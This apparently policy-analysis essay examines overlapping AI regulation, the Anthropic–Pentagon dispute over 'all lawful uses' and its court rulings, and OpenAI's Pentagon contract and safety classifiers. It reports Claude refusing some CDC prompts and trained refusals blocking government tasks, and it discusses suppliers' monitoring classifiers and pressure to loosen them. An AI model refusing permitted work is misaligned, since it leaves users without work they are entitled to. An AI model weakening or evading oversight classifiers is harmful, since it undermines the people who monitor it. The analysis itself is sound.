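Even an accurate count would not show that overlap adds little work. Etemad asked whether an organisation could obey every rule at once, and it nearly always can. In the pollution example, a factory could also obey both agencies by reporting in metric and imperial units, but it would have to do the work twice. In Etemad's figures from 15 organisations, those that handled each jurisdiction separately produced three to five sets of documents per system, with 60–70% of the content repeated. They also missed an average of 15% of the requirements. If that figure is right, overlapping rules can reduce compliance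 even when they do not conflict.

### Ways to coordinate

Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012) that merging agencies will not solve the problems of overlapping authority. They recommend coordination instead, through duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies and joint policymaking. They think this can reduce costs and contradictions while preserving the benefits of having several agencies, such as competition between them. Their argument is based on legal and institutional analysis, and the measured evidence for particular remedies is uneven.

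Naming a lead authority to act first removes the uncertainty that causes the volunteer's dilemma. The AI Act does something similar in finance, where, as Reed and colleagues note, it gives supervisory powers to financial regulators. But a lead authority can be slow or lenient, and the others may be unable to step in.

The 2008 collapse of Washington Mutual, which had $300 billion in assets, was the largest bank failure in American history. Its main supervisor was the federal Office of Thrift Supervision, and the FDIC had backup powers. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a congressional investigation blamed the failure largely on delays caused by inconsistent oversight between the two agencies. CSBS objected to the use of this case against state supervisors, who had no part in it. It added that the FDIC's board, influenced by other federal supervisors, had severely restricted the agency's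 backup powers.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend tripwires, meaning conditions set in advance that let a more distant supervisor step in, especially in hard times and at large banks. For AI, a tripwire might be a certain number of complaints about one model, or a supplier's warning that a new version has failed a test. The bank study shows why tripwires might be useful but did not test them.

When agencies write rules together, they can settle contradictions before companies have to. Freeman and Rossi cite the fuel economy and greenhouse gas standards that two American agencies wrote jointly for cars. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found a smaller effect on firms' overheads for topics where agencies wrote rules jointly, which gives this some statistical support, though only on costs to firms.

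The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, have written joint draft guidelines on the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act. They also planned joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act, according to LexBlog. These could settle, for example, whether one impact assessment can satisfy both laws. But if a shared definition is wrong, oversight under both laws could fail for the same reason.

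**Mutual recognition.** Authorities can save more work by accepting one another's examinations, and the evidence on this is better. Agarwal and colleagues compared state-chartered banks in the two years before and after they began to alternate between state and federal examiners. The control group consisted of similar banks and savings institutions that had only federal supervisors throughout.

After the change, the state-chartered banks had lower expenses and slightly higher profits than the control group. They also got better ratings, held slightly less capital and reported fewer bad loans. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to more lenient supervision. They assume that the stricter federal examiner had prevailed when federal and state examiners examined a bank together.

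Supervision became more lenient even though federal supervisors considered a state's reports, budget and accreditation before accepting its examinations, and kept banks with poor ratings out of the rotation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a federal examiner finds 80% of a bank's serious problems and a state examiner finds 50%. If both examine the bank independently in the same year, together they find 90%. If they alternate years, they find an average of 65% each year. The real switch to alternation also meant fewer examinations, so the bank data cannot show how much of the leniency came from relying on state examiners and how much from examining less often.

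Sharing a document is less risky than accepting another authority's verdict. If a bank wrote one impact assessment for both its data protection authority and its AI regulator, each could still reach its own conclusion. But both would miss whatever the bank left out, so at least one would need the power to run its own tests.

Regulators can also pool what they know about failures in a shared incident record, like the repository proposed for military AI incidents. Suppose three regulators each receive four complaints about the same credit-scoring model, and each opens an investigation only after ten. None of them will investigate, although a shared record would show 12 complaints in total.

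Such patterns are likely in AI because many firms use the same few models. Reed and colleagues cite the Mills Review, a 2026 review for the FCA, which warned that a change in a shared model could affect many firms at once without being obvious at any one of them. The review recommended that the FCA use AI to monitor for such problems across the industry. Neither the warning nor the example with 12 complaints shows how many failures a shared record would prevent.

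A shared record could also make companies more reluctant to report. A bank that tells one regulator about a biased model would be telling all of them, and its expected fines would rise as in the earlier example. Regulators could reduce that risk by agreeing on a lower combined penalty for companies that report promptly and fix the problem. They would still need to penalise companies that failed to monitor their systems, or companies would still be safer not reporting.

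## When a supplier's terms forbid what the law allows

If one law orders a hospital to delete patient records after five years and another orders it to keep them for ten, the hospital cannot obey both. More often, when two rules conflict, one is just stricter than the other. A company may tell its drivers to stay under 50 miles an hour on a road where the legal limit is 60, and a driver who obeys the company also obeys the law.

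Anthropic's terms were stricter than American law but did not conflict with it, since no law required the Pentagon to use Claude in the ways the terms ruled out. The dispute arose because Pentagon officials objected to the terms being stricter than the law. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in March 2026 that the supply-chain risk from Anthropic grew when it insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law".

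### From a contract to a ban

In July 2025 the department's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The department had already given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, despite Anthropic's prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's AI platforms. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

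Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 then required an "any lawful use" clause in the department's contracts for AI services. The memorandum bound the department's officials, not Anthropic. Those officials could not resolve the conflict by following the stricter rule, because a contract could not both accept Anthropic's terms and include the clause. A contracting officer had to persuade Anthropic to change its terms or buy from another supplier, unless the Barrier Removal Board waived the clause. No statute required the clause.

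Officials had until 8 July to put the clause into contracts, but on 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and told him to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them.

He threatened two penalties. The department could label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or it could invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, and compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

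Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

On 3 March Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael, who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". They never reached a deal, and days later the department's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

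### The case for each side

The Pentagon's central argument was about who should control the use of force. The armed forces answer to an elected president, and Congress can ban a weapon or cut its funding. Voters did not elect Anthropic's executives and cannot remove them. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a statement by Todd Blanche of the Justice Department that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company".

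Another argument for an "all lawful uses" clause was practical. A commander has to know before an operation whether a tool will work, but people can disagree about what counts as autonomous warfare or mass surveillance. A ship's crew with 90 seconds to respond to a swarm of drones cannot spend that time asking a company for an exception. If the ship used models from four suppliers, the crew might also have to remember four sets of private rules for the same task. Under the clause, the military's own lawyers could settle the limits in advance.

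Anthropic argued that Claude was not fit for the two uses. Amodei told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. In surveillance, Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also thought that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said the limits were based on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess military operations.

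On this view, whether a use is lawful has little bearing on whether a particular model can do it safely. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment over the use of force, but the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that this does not require a human in the loop. An "all lawful uses" clause could therefore cover a weapon that picks its own targets, which was the use Anthropic thought its model would get wrong.

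Anthropic also argued that a company may decline to sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a hearing in May, the company's lawyer said the government can choose not to buy a model that does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

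The two positions are surprisingly compatible, since the Pentagon may be entitled to decide how to fight even if Claude is unfit to choose targets. Both sides also accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic.

Hegseth said he had many other vendors, which weakens the claim that Anthropic held a veto over military operations, since the department could turn to another company if Anthropic refused. Anthropic's argument about the models' fitness justifies a limit only until the models improve. But Amodei's public refusal also made a political argument, that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases, and making the models more reliable would not resolve that concern.

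### Two statutes

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because the two designations fell under different rules for court review. Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review an exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The older statute, which applies only to the Pentagon, does not limit review to that court.

| | Defence procurement statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
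|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise "subverting" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Systems protected | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology across federal agencies |
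| Required finding | Exclusion is necessary, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute does not require advance notice | Before the decision, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic

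Judge Lin read the defence procurement statute as a law against hidden attacks. Congress passed it out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's 2012 instructions attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them in emails. Lin held that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on a contract term.

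The government also changed its account of the danger during the case. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to a deployed model, the government dropped that claim and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin replied that the department tests each new version and controls when it goes into use.

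She found that the department had also skipped its own safeguards. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The statute also requires the Secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that did not discuss any milder measures. The government conceded procedural errors but called them harmless.

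These checks within the government on the power to exclude a supplier failed. Michael held both roles, so any error in his view of Anthropic carried over into the assessment. A separate assessor might have asked why the department could not just let the contract lapse. The letters contained little for Congress to examine, and Congress did not ask for more.

Lin also ruled on actions that went beyond the designation. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin found that the president's order and Hegseth's actions violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that the company should have had a chance to respond first.

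### Why the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon

The statute that Judge Gregory Katsas interpreted for the D.C. Circuit majority does not contain the word "adversary". The main question was whether "manipulate" covers a supplier that openly limits what its product does. The majority took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", as quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court.

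Under those definitions, a company controls how a model operates by building restrictions into it, and the model denies a function when it refuses a task. Katsas wrote that the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and she thought it had to mean something similar. She concluded from the text and legislative history that Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a limit the department considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

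Her objection matters for every supplier with a usage policy, and almost all software licences limit what the customer may do. The majority's reading removes a protection that Henderson would have kept, the need to show bad intent. An agency head must still find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, so these suppliers do not automatically become security risks.

The D.C. Circuit majority also saw the facts differently. It relied on Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and on occasions when those restrictions had stopped government users from completing tasks. It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred using Claude in an ongoing overseas operation. Katsas concluded that the department could not be sure Claude would work when needed.

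Lin had considered similar incidents and found them minor. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In a comment to a software vendor, an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

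The refusals show that a supplier can limit a model through training as well as by contract. A refusal learned in training is part of the model wherever it is used, so it needs no enforcement, unlike the usage policy. It is also less predictable than a contract, because neither the supplier nor the customer can be certain which requests will trigger it.

This weakens the link between the Pentagon's demand and the risk it described. Accepting "all lawful uses" would have changed the contract but not the model. The government told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said, and she took this as a concession that signing would not have protected the company. But a supplier that accepted the clause would have had less reason to train such refusals into its next version, so the clause might have reduced the risk over time.

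### Where the rulings disagree

The courts split in large part because they applied different statutes. A court could hold without contradiction that Anthropic is not an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system but is a "person" who might "manipulate" one. The courts also reviewed different actions, and Katsas did not have to decide whether Hegseth could order private companies to boycott Anthropic.

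They disagree about why Hegseth acted. Katsas agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the passage in which he pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for limits since its founding and the department had still given it a contract. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the clause. Henderson did not reach the question because she thought the statute gave Hegseth no power to act.

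Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years. Nobody had called the company a supply-chain risk until newspapers covered the disagreement, and Hegseth's announcement accused it of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's email suggested that the department still wanted a deal the day after the formal determination.

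The order of events does not show which judge was right, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the government's position in the same public statement, and the penalties came the next day. To tell whether the refusal or the criticism caused the penalties, one would need a supplier that refused quietly, or one that criticised the department but signed. The government said it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence, but Lin was not persuaded.

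The judges also differed on how far to trust the government on national security. Katsas thought the subject called for "more deference". He said the President and the Secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin accepted that the government deserves deference but would not extend it to reasons that kept changing and had little evidence behind them.

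The war with Iran may have had some influence on the Washington court's refusal in April to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. It argued that the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required.

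The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and they are better evidence of the court's willingness to step in than of how it would read this statute. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues on the merits that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words support the opposite reading.

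Lin's ruling may not be final either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that an appeal was likely. An earlier appeal, against her temporary order from March, had been on hold while both sides waited for the Washington decision.

For now, the two rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects most of Anthropic's other business, because it covers the boycott and the president's order to civilian agencies. Even before that ruling, the Justice Department had told her court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the legal briefing *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

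### How long a supplier's limit lasts

Anthropic's two prohibitions lasted only as long as the Pentagon was willing to accept them. There is no public evidence that anyone at the department broke them, but they no longer applied once the department moved to other suppliers' models. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban.

The Pentagon needs only one capable supplier to agree, so having more suppliers makes a private limit weaker. Suppose five companies could each provide a suitable model, and each independently has an 80% chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the fear of being excluded lowers each company's chance of refusing to 50%, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 3%. (The percentages are invented, and real suppliers watch one another, so their decisions would not be independent.)

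Each additional supplier gives the department another chance to find one that permits the use it wants, whereas an additional independent inspector is one more party that could object. Only a statute would reliably keep a limit in place whichever supplier the department chose.

A government can also make refusal far more expensive than an ordinary customer can. A bank that disliked Anthropic's terms could cancel its own contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, at least ten times the maximum value of the July 2025 agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Lin's orders prevented much of the loss, but other suppliers could see the threat before any court intervened.

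Some suppliers may now drop a restriction before negotiations start. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, but these associations represent contractors, who benefit from limits on the government's power over them. Nobody has shown that a particular company changed its terms in response. If one did, the public might never find out, because there would be no refusal and no lawsuit.

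The Pentagon's power over a supplier has limits, however. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the exclusion in court, other parts of the government were discussing Anthropic's new model, Mythos, with the company. Lin cited reports that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it. A supplier whose model is hard to replace can evidently lose one contract and still find customers in the same government. Her ruling does not describe the terms on which those agencies used Mythos, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's two prohibitions applied.

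The dispute was also unusual. The president attacked the company by name, the country was at war within days, and both sides argued in public. A supplier that negotiates a narrow restriction with a civilian agency might keep it for years without anyone outside noticing. To find out how typical Anthropic's experience was, an auditor with access to the Pentagon's AI contracts could count how many contained a supplier's restriction on 9 January, the date of the memorandum, and how many of those restrictions remained after 8 July, when the clause was due.

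## When one rule takes its content from another

OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". The contract also sets limits, but several of them apply only where the law or Pentagon policy already imposes a requirement. This is incorporation by reference, in which one rule adopts the content of another by citing it. Doing this saves drafting work and keeps the two rules from contradicting each other, but a change to the cited rule can change the rule that cites it.

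Whether a change to the cited rule carries over to the rule that cites it depends on the wording. A static, or dated, reference cites a rule as it stood on a particular day. A dynamic, or moving, reference cites whatever the rule requires when the reference is applied. Suppose a contract requires a drone to pass the flight tests in an army manual, and the 2023 edition calls for 100 hours of flying. The table shows how many hours the contract would require after the army changed the manual.

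| What the army does later | Contract cites the 2023 edition | Contract cites the current edition | Contract cites the 2023 edition or any stricter successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts the test to 20 hours | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Raises it to 200 hours | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Withdraws the manual | 100 | None | 100 |

With a moving reference, the army can weaken the contract without asking the manufacturer. A dated reference prevents that but also misses any later improvements, and after ten years it may require tests of parts that no drone still uses. The wording in the last column avoids both problems, although lawyers could argue for months over whether a manual with more flying hours and fewer crash tests is stricter.

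Even a dated reference preserves only the text of the rule it cites. If the army closes its test range, the contract still requires 100 hours, but there may be nobody to supervise them.

Many private carbon standards also borrow public rules made under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. These standards certify that a project, such as a wind farm, has cut emissions, so that its owner can sell credits. Shared rules make credits from different schemes easier to compare, but they also spread mistakes, a problem known as common-cause failure. If a treaty method credits a wind farm with 10,000 tonnes of emissions it never saved, every standard that uses the method will repeat the error.

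However, the Pentagon can rewrite the policies that its contract with OpenAI cites, while the owner of a wind farm cannot rewrite the treaty's rules to earn more credits.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The most important of those policies is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued on 25 January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The department must design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

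Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. It also criticised the 2023 version for replacing "shall", which indicates a legal obligation, with "will". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, defends the vagueness on the grounds that the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while planners can study a bridge for days before a strike. But a contract that borrows such a flexible phrase probably also adopts the department's interpretation of it.

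The testing rules are more specific. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt to it. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. When the software changes, the department must check that the safety features still work. These rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, however the department buys them.

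Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, once before formal development and again before fielding, or operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. A weapon therefore needs six approvals from four people, and an official who takes part both times could repeat the same mistake about how it chooses targets.

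Before development, the officials look at the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look at results, including evidence that the department can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, mission or targets later change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A new AI model might be such a change, but the directive gives no test for deciding this.

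Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided an operator supervises them and they target equipment and not people
- weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a beam that disables a drone's electronics.

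The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told the publication that the exemption made an armed robot dog easier to develop.

The Deputy Secretary's waiver for "urgent military need" covers only the senior review, so the rules on testing and human judgment still apply, as they do to the exempt weapons. To drop those rules too, the department would have to amend the directive or use another power, such as the Barrier Removal Board's.

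There appears to be no public count of how often the department has used the review. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Lawfare describes confusion inside the department over the 2012 version, which some leaders treated as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems at all. A low count would be hard to interpret because teams might have ignored the review, kept an operator in charge of choosing targets so they wouldn't need it, or had few autonomous weapons to submit.

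The directive also takes some of its content from other documents, requiring AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI and its "responsible AI" strategy. In October 2026, GAO, Congress's audit office, published a review of Pentagon projects, including some for target recognition. According to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), officials told the auditors that projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Citing guidelines in a directive has little effect if staff do not follow them.

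### OpenAI's contract, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives what the company calls the relevant contract language, along with two sentences added on 2 March. The table shows what each limit depends on.

| Subject | Published limit | What the limit depends on | If the Pentagon loosens its own policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General use | "All lawful purposes" | Law, operational requirements, and safety and oversight protocols that the text does not name | The limit may loosen |
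| Autonomous weapons | The model will not "independently direct" them where human control is required | Law, regulation or department policy, with no date | The limit appears to loosen |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The model will not take over decisions that need a human's approval | The same | The limit appears to loosen |
| Testing | Rigorous testing before deployment | Directive 3000.09, dated 25 January 2023 | The limit stays |
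| Intelligence | Rules on private information, and no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans | The Constitution, two statutes, a presidential order and department directives | The part that rests on directives may loosen |
| Domestic policing | None, except where the law permits it | The Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other law | No change |
| Domestic surveillance (added 2 March) | No intentional surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data | Mostly the contract's own words | The limit probably stays |

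OpenAI maintains that changes in law or policy cannot loosen the contract because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The testing clause supports this, since it gives the directive's date and states the duty to test. If the department dropped that duty from the directive, the contract would still contain it.

The clause on autonomous weapons forbids a use "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but does not give a date. The present tense could mean the policy in force when the contract was signed, as OpenAI reads it, or when somebody uses the model. The next sentence of the contract does give a date, which favours the second reading because it suggests the drafters knew how to fix a version when they wanted to. But OpenAI has not published the whole contract, and another clause could fix the date for all of it.

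The clause applies where policy requires human "control", but the directive it appears to borrow from requires human "judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the directive never requires human control of an autonomous weapon, so the clause prohibits nothing that the directive allows. OpenAI could reply that both sides used "control" as shorthand for the directive's standard. Either way, the clause adds no requirement for human control where the law and the department have none.

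It can also be unclear whether a citation to a statute by name includes later amendments. The intelligence clause cites the National Security Act of 1947, which Congress has amended many times since. The year is part of the statute's name, so it does not show that the parties meant the original text. The clause also cites Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering that any president can amend without Congress.

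The sentences added in March depend less on other rules. They prohibit deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. According to OpenAI, the department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

The added sentences cover only intentional surveillance, not the unintended collection that worried Amodei. An analyst who asks OpenAI's model to map a foreign company's contacts might get a list that includes hundreds of Americans. The contract would probably not prohibit that search, although the rules on private information might limit what the analyst could do with the list.

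### Controls that OpenAI runs itself

OpenAI mainly argues that its contract is only one of its safeguards. It runs the model on cloud servers, and the department does not get a copy to install on a drone or another device. OpenAI also runs its own safety software, including classifiers, which flag suspicious prompts or answers. It can update these classifiers, and it has engineers and safety researchers with security clearances working with the department. OpenAI said its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

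These controls do not depend on what Directive 3000.09 requires. If the department allowed a new use of autonomous weapons, OpenAI's classifiers could still flag it. The controls also address the main weakness of Anthropic's arrangement, which was that the supplier could not see the prompts. OpenAI wrote that its setup lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines.

One argument that the agreement adds little is that the contract prohibits less than those red lines do. One of OpenAI's stated red lines is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause prohibits this only if the model acts "independently" and another rule requires human control. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks its terms, but a use that crosses the red line without breaking a term would not give it that right.

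OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so a cloud-only service could not power them. This is plausible for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its communications. But the directive's definition depends on whether an operator intervenes, not on where the model runs. A drone with a good connection could send pictures to a model in the cloud and receive a target in return. Running the model only in the cloud makes such a weapon less practical but does not rule it out.

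How well the controls work is unknown. OpenAI has not published how many prompts its classifiers have flagged on the classified network, or what its staff there can see and report to the company. A cleared engineer who noticed a breach might be unable to describe it to colleagues who lack clearance. The clause on autonomous weapons may never have applied. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the department is not publicly known to use any leading AI model inside such weapons.

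Based on the published evidence, OpenAI can probably detect more than Anthropic could, but its contract prohibits less on autonomous weapons. The classifiers are therefore the more valuable part of the arrangement, as long as the Pentagon lets OpenAI keep control of them.

### A presidential memorandum

*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, affects both the policy that OpenAI's contract cites and the controls that OpenAI runs. It gave the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. If the contract's reference to department policy includes later revisions, the contract's meaning could now change every year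 without OpenAI signing anything.

Memorandum 11 does not specify whether the new directive should be stricter or looser. The directive must follow the memorandum's general policy, which calls for both rigorous testing and the removal of "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment. Freedberg (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, 2026) described the order as a sweeping revision of Biden-era guardrails. Tan (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, 2026) argued for updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them.

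It is unclear whether the department issued the update or what, if anything, it changed. No reliable public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The department may still have met the deadline, because it could restrict a new version even though it cleared the 2023 one for public release.

Some members of Congress should know about any change to the directive, because the 2024 defence act requires the Secretary to describe and explain it to the defence committees within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. OpenAI may also know if it needs the current policy to interpret its contract. If neither the company nor the public could read a new version, outsiders could not tell what the clause on autonomous weapons now prohibits.

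Trump's national security AI memorandum revoked some Biden administration restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. A contract that adopted those restrictions by referring to "current guidance" would have lost them, while one that cited the guidance by date would have kept them.

The memorandum could have a larger effect on OpenAI's own controls. It orders national security agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". The last phrase might apply to the whole list or only to modifications.

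Suppose a planner asks OpenAI's model to rank targets and a classifier blocks the request. If the phrase applies only to modifications, the classifier gives OpenAI a forbidden ability to prevent use, even if the department knew about it from the start. If the phrase applies to the whole list, the classifier is acceptable if the department has approved it. Under either reading, OpenAI would need approval before any update that materially changed the system. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the "full discretion" that OpenAI said in February it had over its safety software.

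The memorandum instructs officials and does not bind OpenAI directly. If officials wanted terms different from February's, they would have to negotiate them with OpenAI or find another supplier. No public evidence shows that they have asked OpenAI to give up its classifiers, and a department that wants reliable software has reasons to keep some of them.

The officials can threaten to end a company's contracts during negotiations. The memorandum tells them to do so, as far as the law permits, if the company has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. This also applies to subcontractors, including suppliers that reach the Pentagon through an integrator. An agency can make an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

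A single blocked prompt would hardly be a pattern, but a supplier whose classifiers regularly blocked lawful military tasks might be at risk. Suppliers would struggle to know in advance how many refusals are too many, so a cautious one might loosen its classifiers before anyone complained. Its contract would stay the same, and only people who could see which prompts the classifiers let through would know about the change.

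### Writing the directive into law

The more rules borrow from one directive, the more depends on the official who can change it. Suppose a statute, a contract and a directive each require human judgment in their own words, and each has a 20% chance of losing the requirement in the next few years. If the chances are independent, the chance that all three lose it is 0.8% (0.2³). If the statute and the contract instead refer to whatever the directive requires, that chance rises to 20%.

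Congress can reduce this dependence by writing the requirement into law, but so far it has mostly asked the department to report. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws, requires the Secretary to send the defence committees the reasons for a waiver, a description of the weapon and the expected duration within 30 days of the waiver. The notice must be unclassified, although the Secretary may add a classified annex, so the public might learn of a waiver if the committees released the notice.

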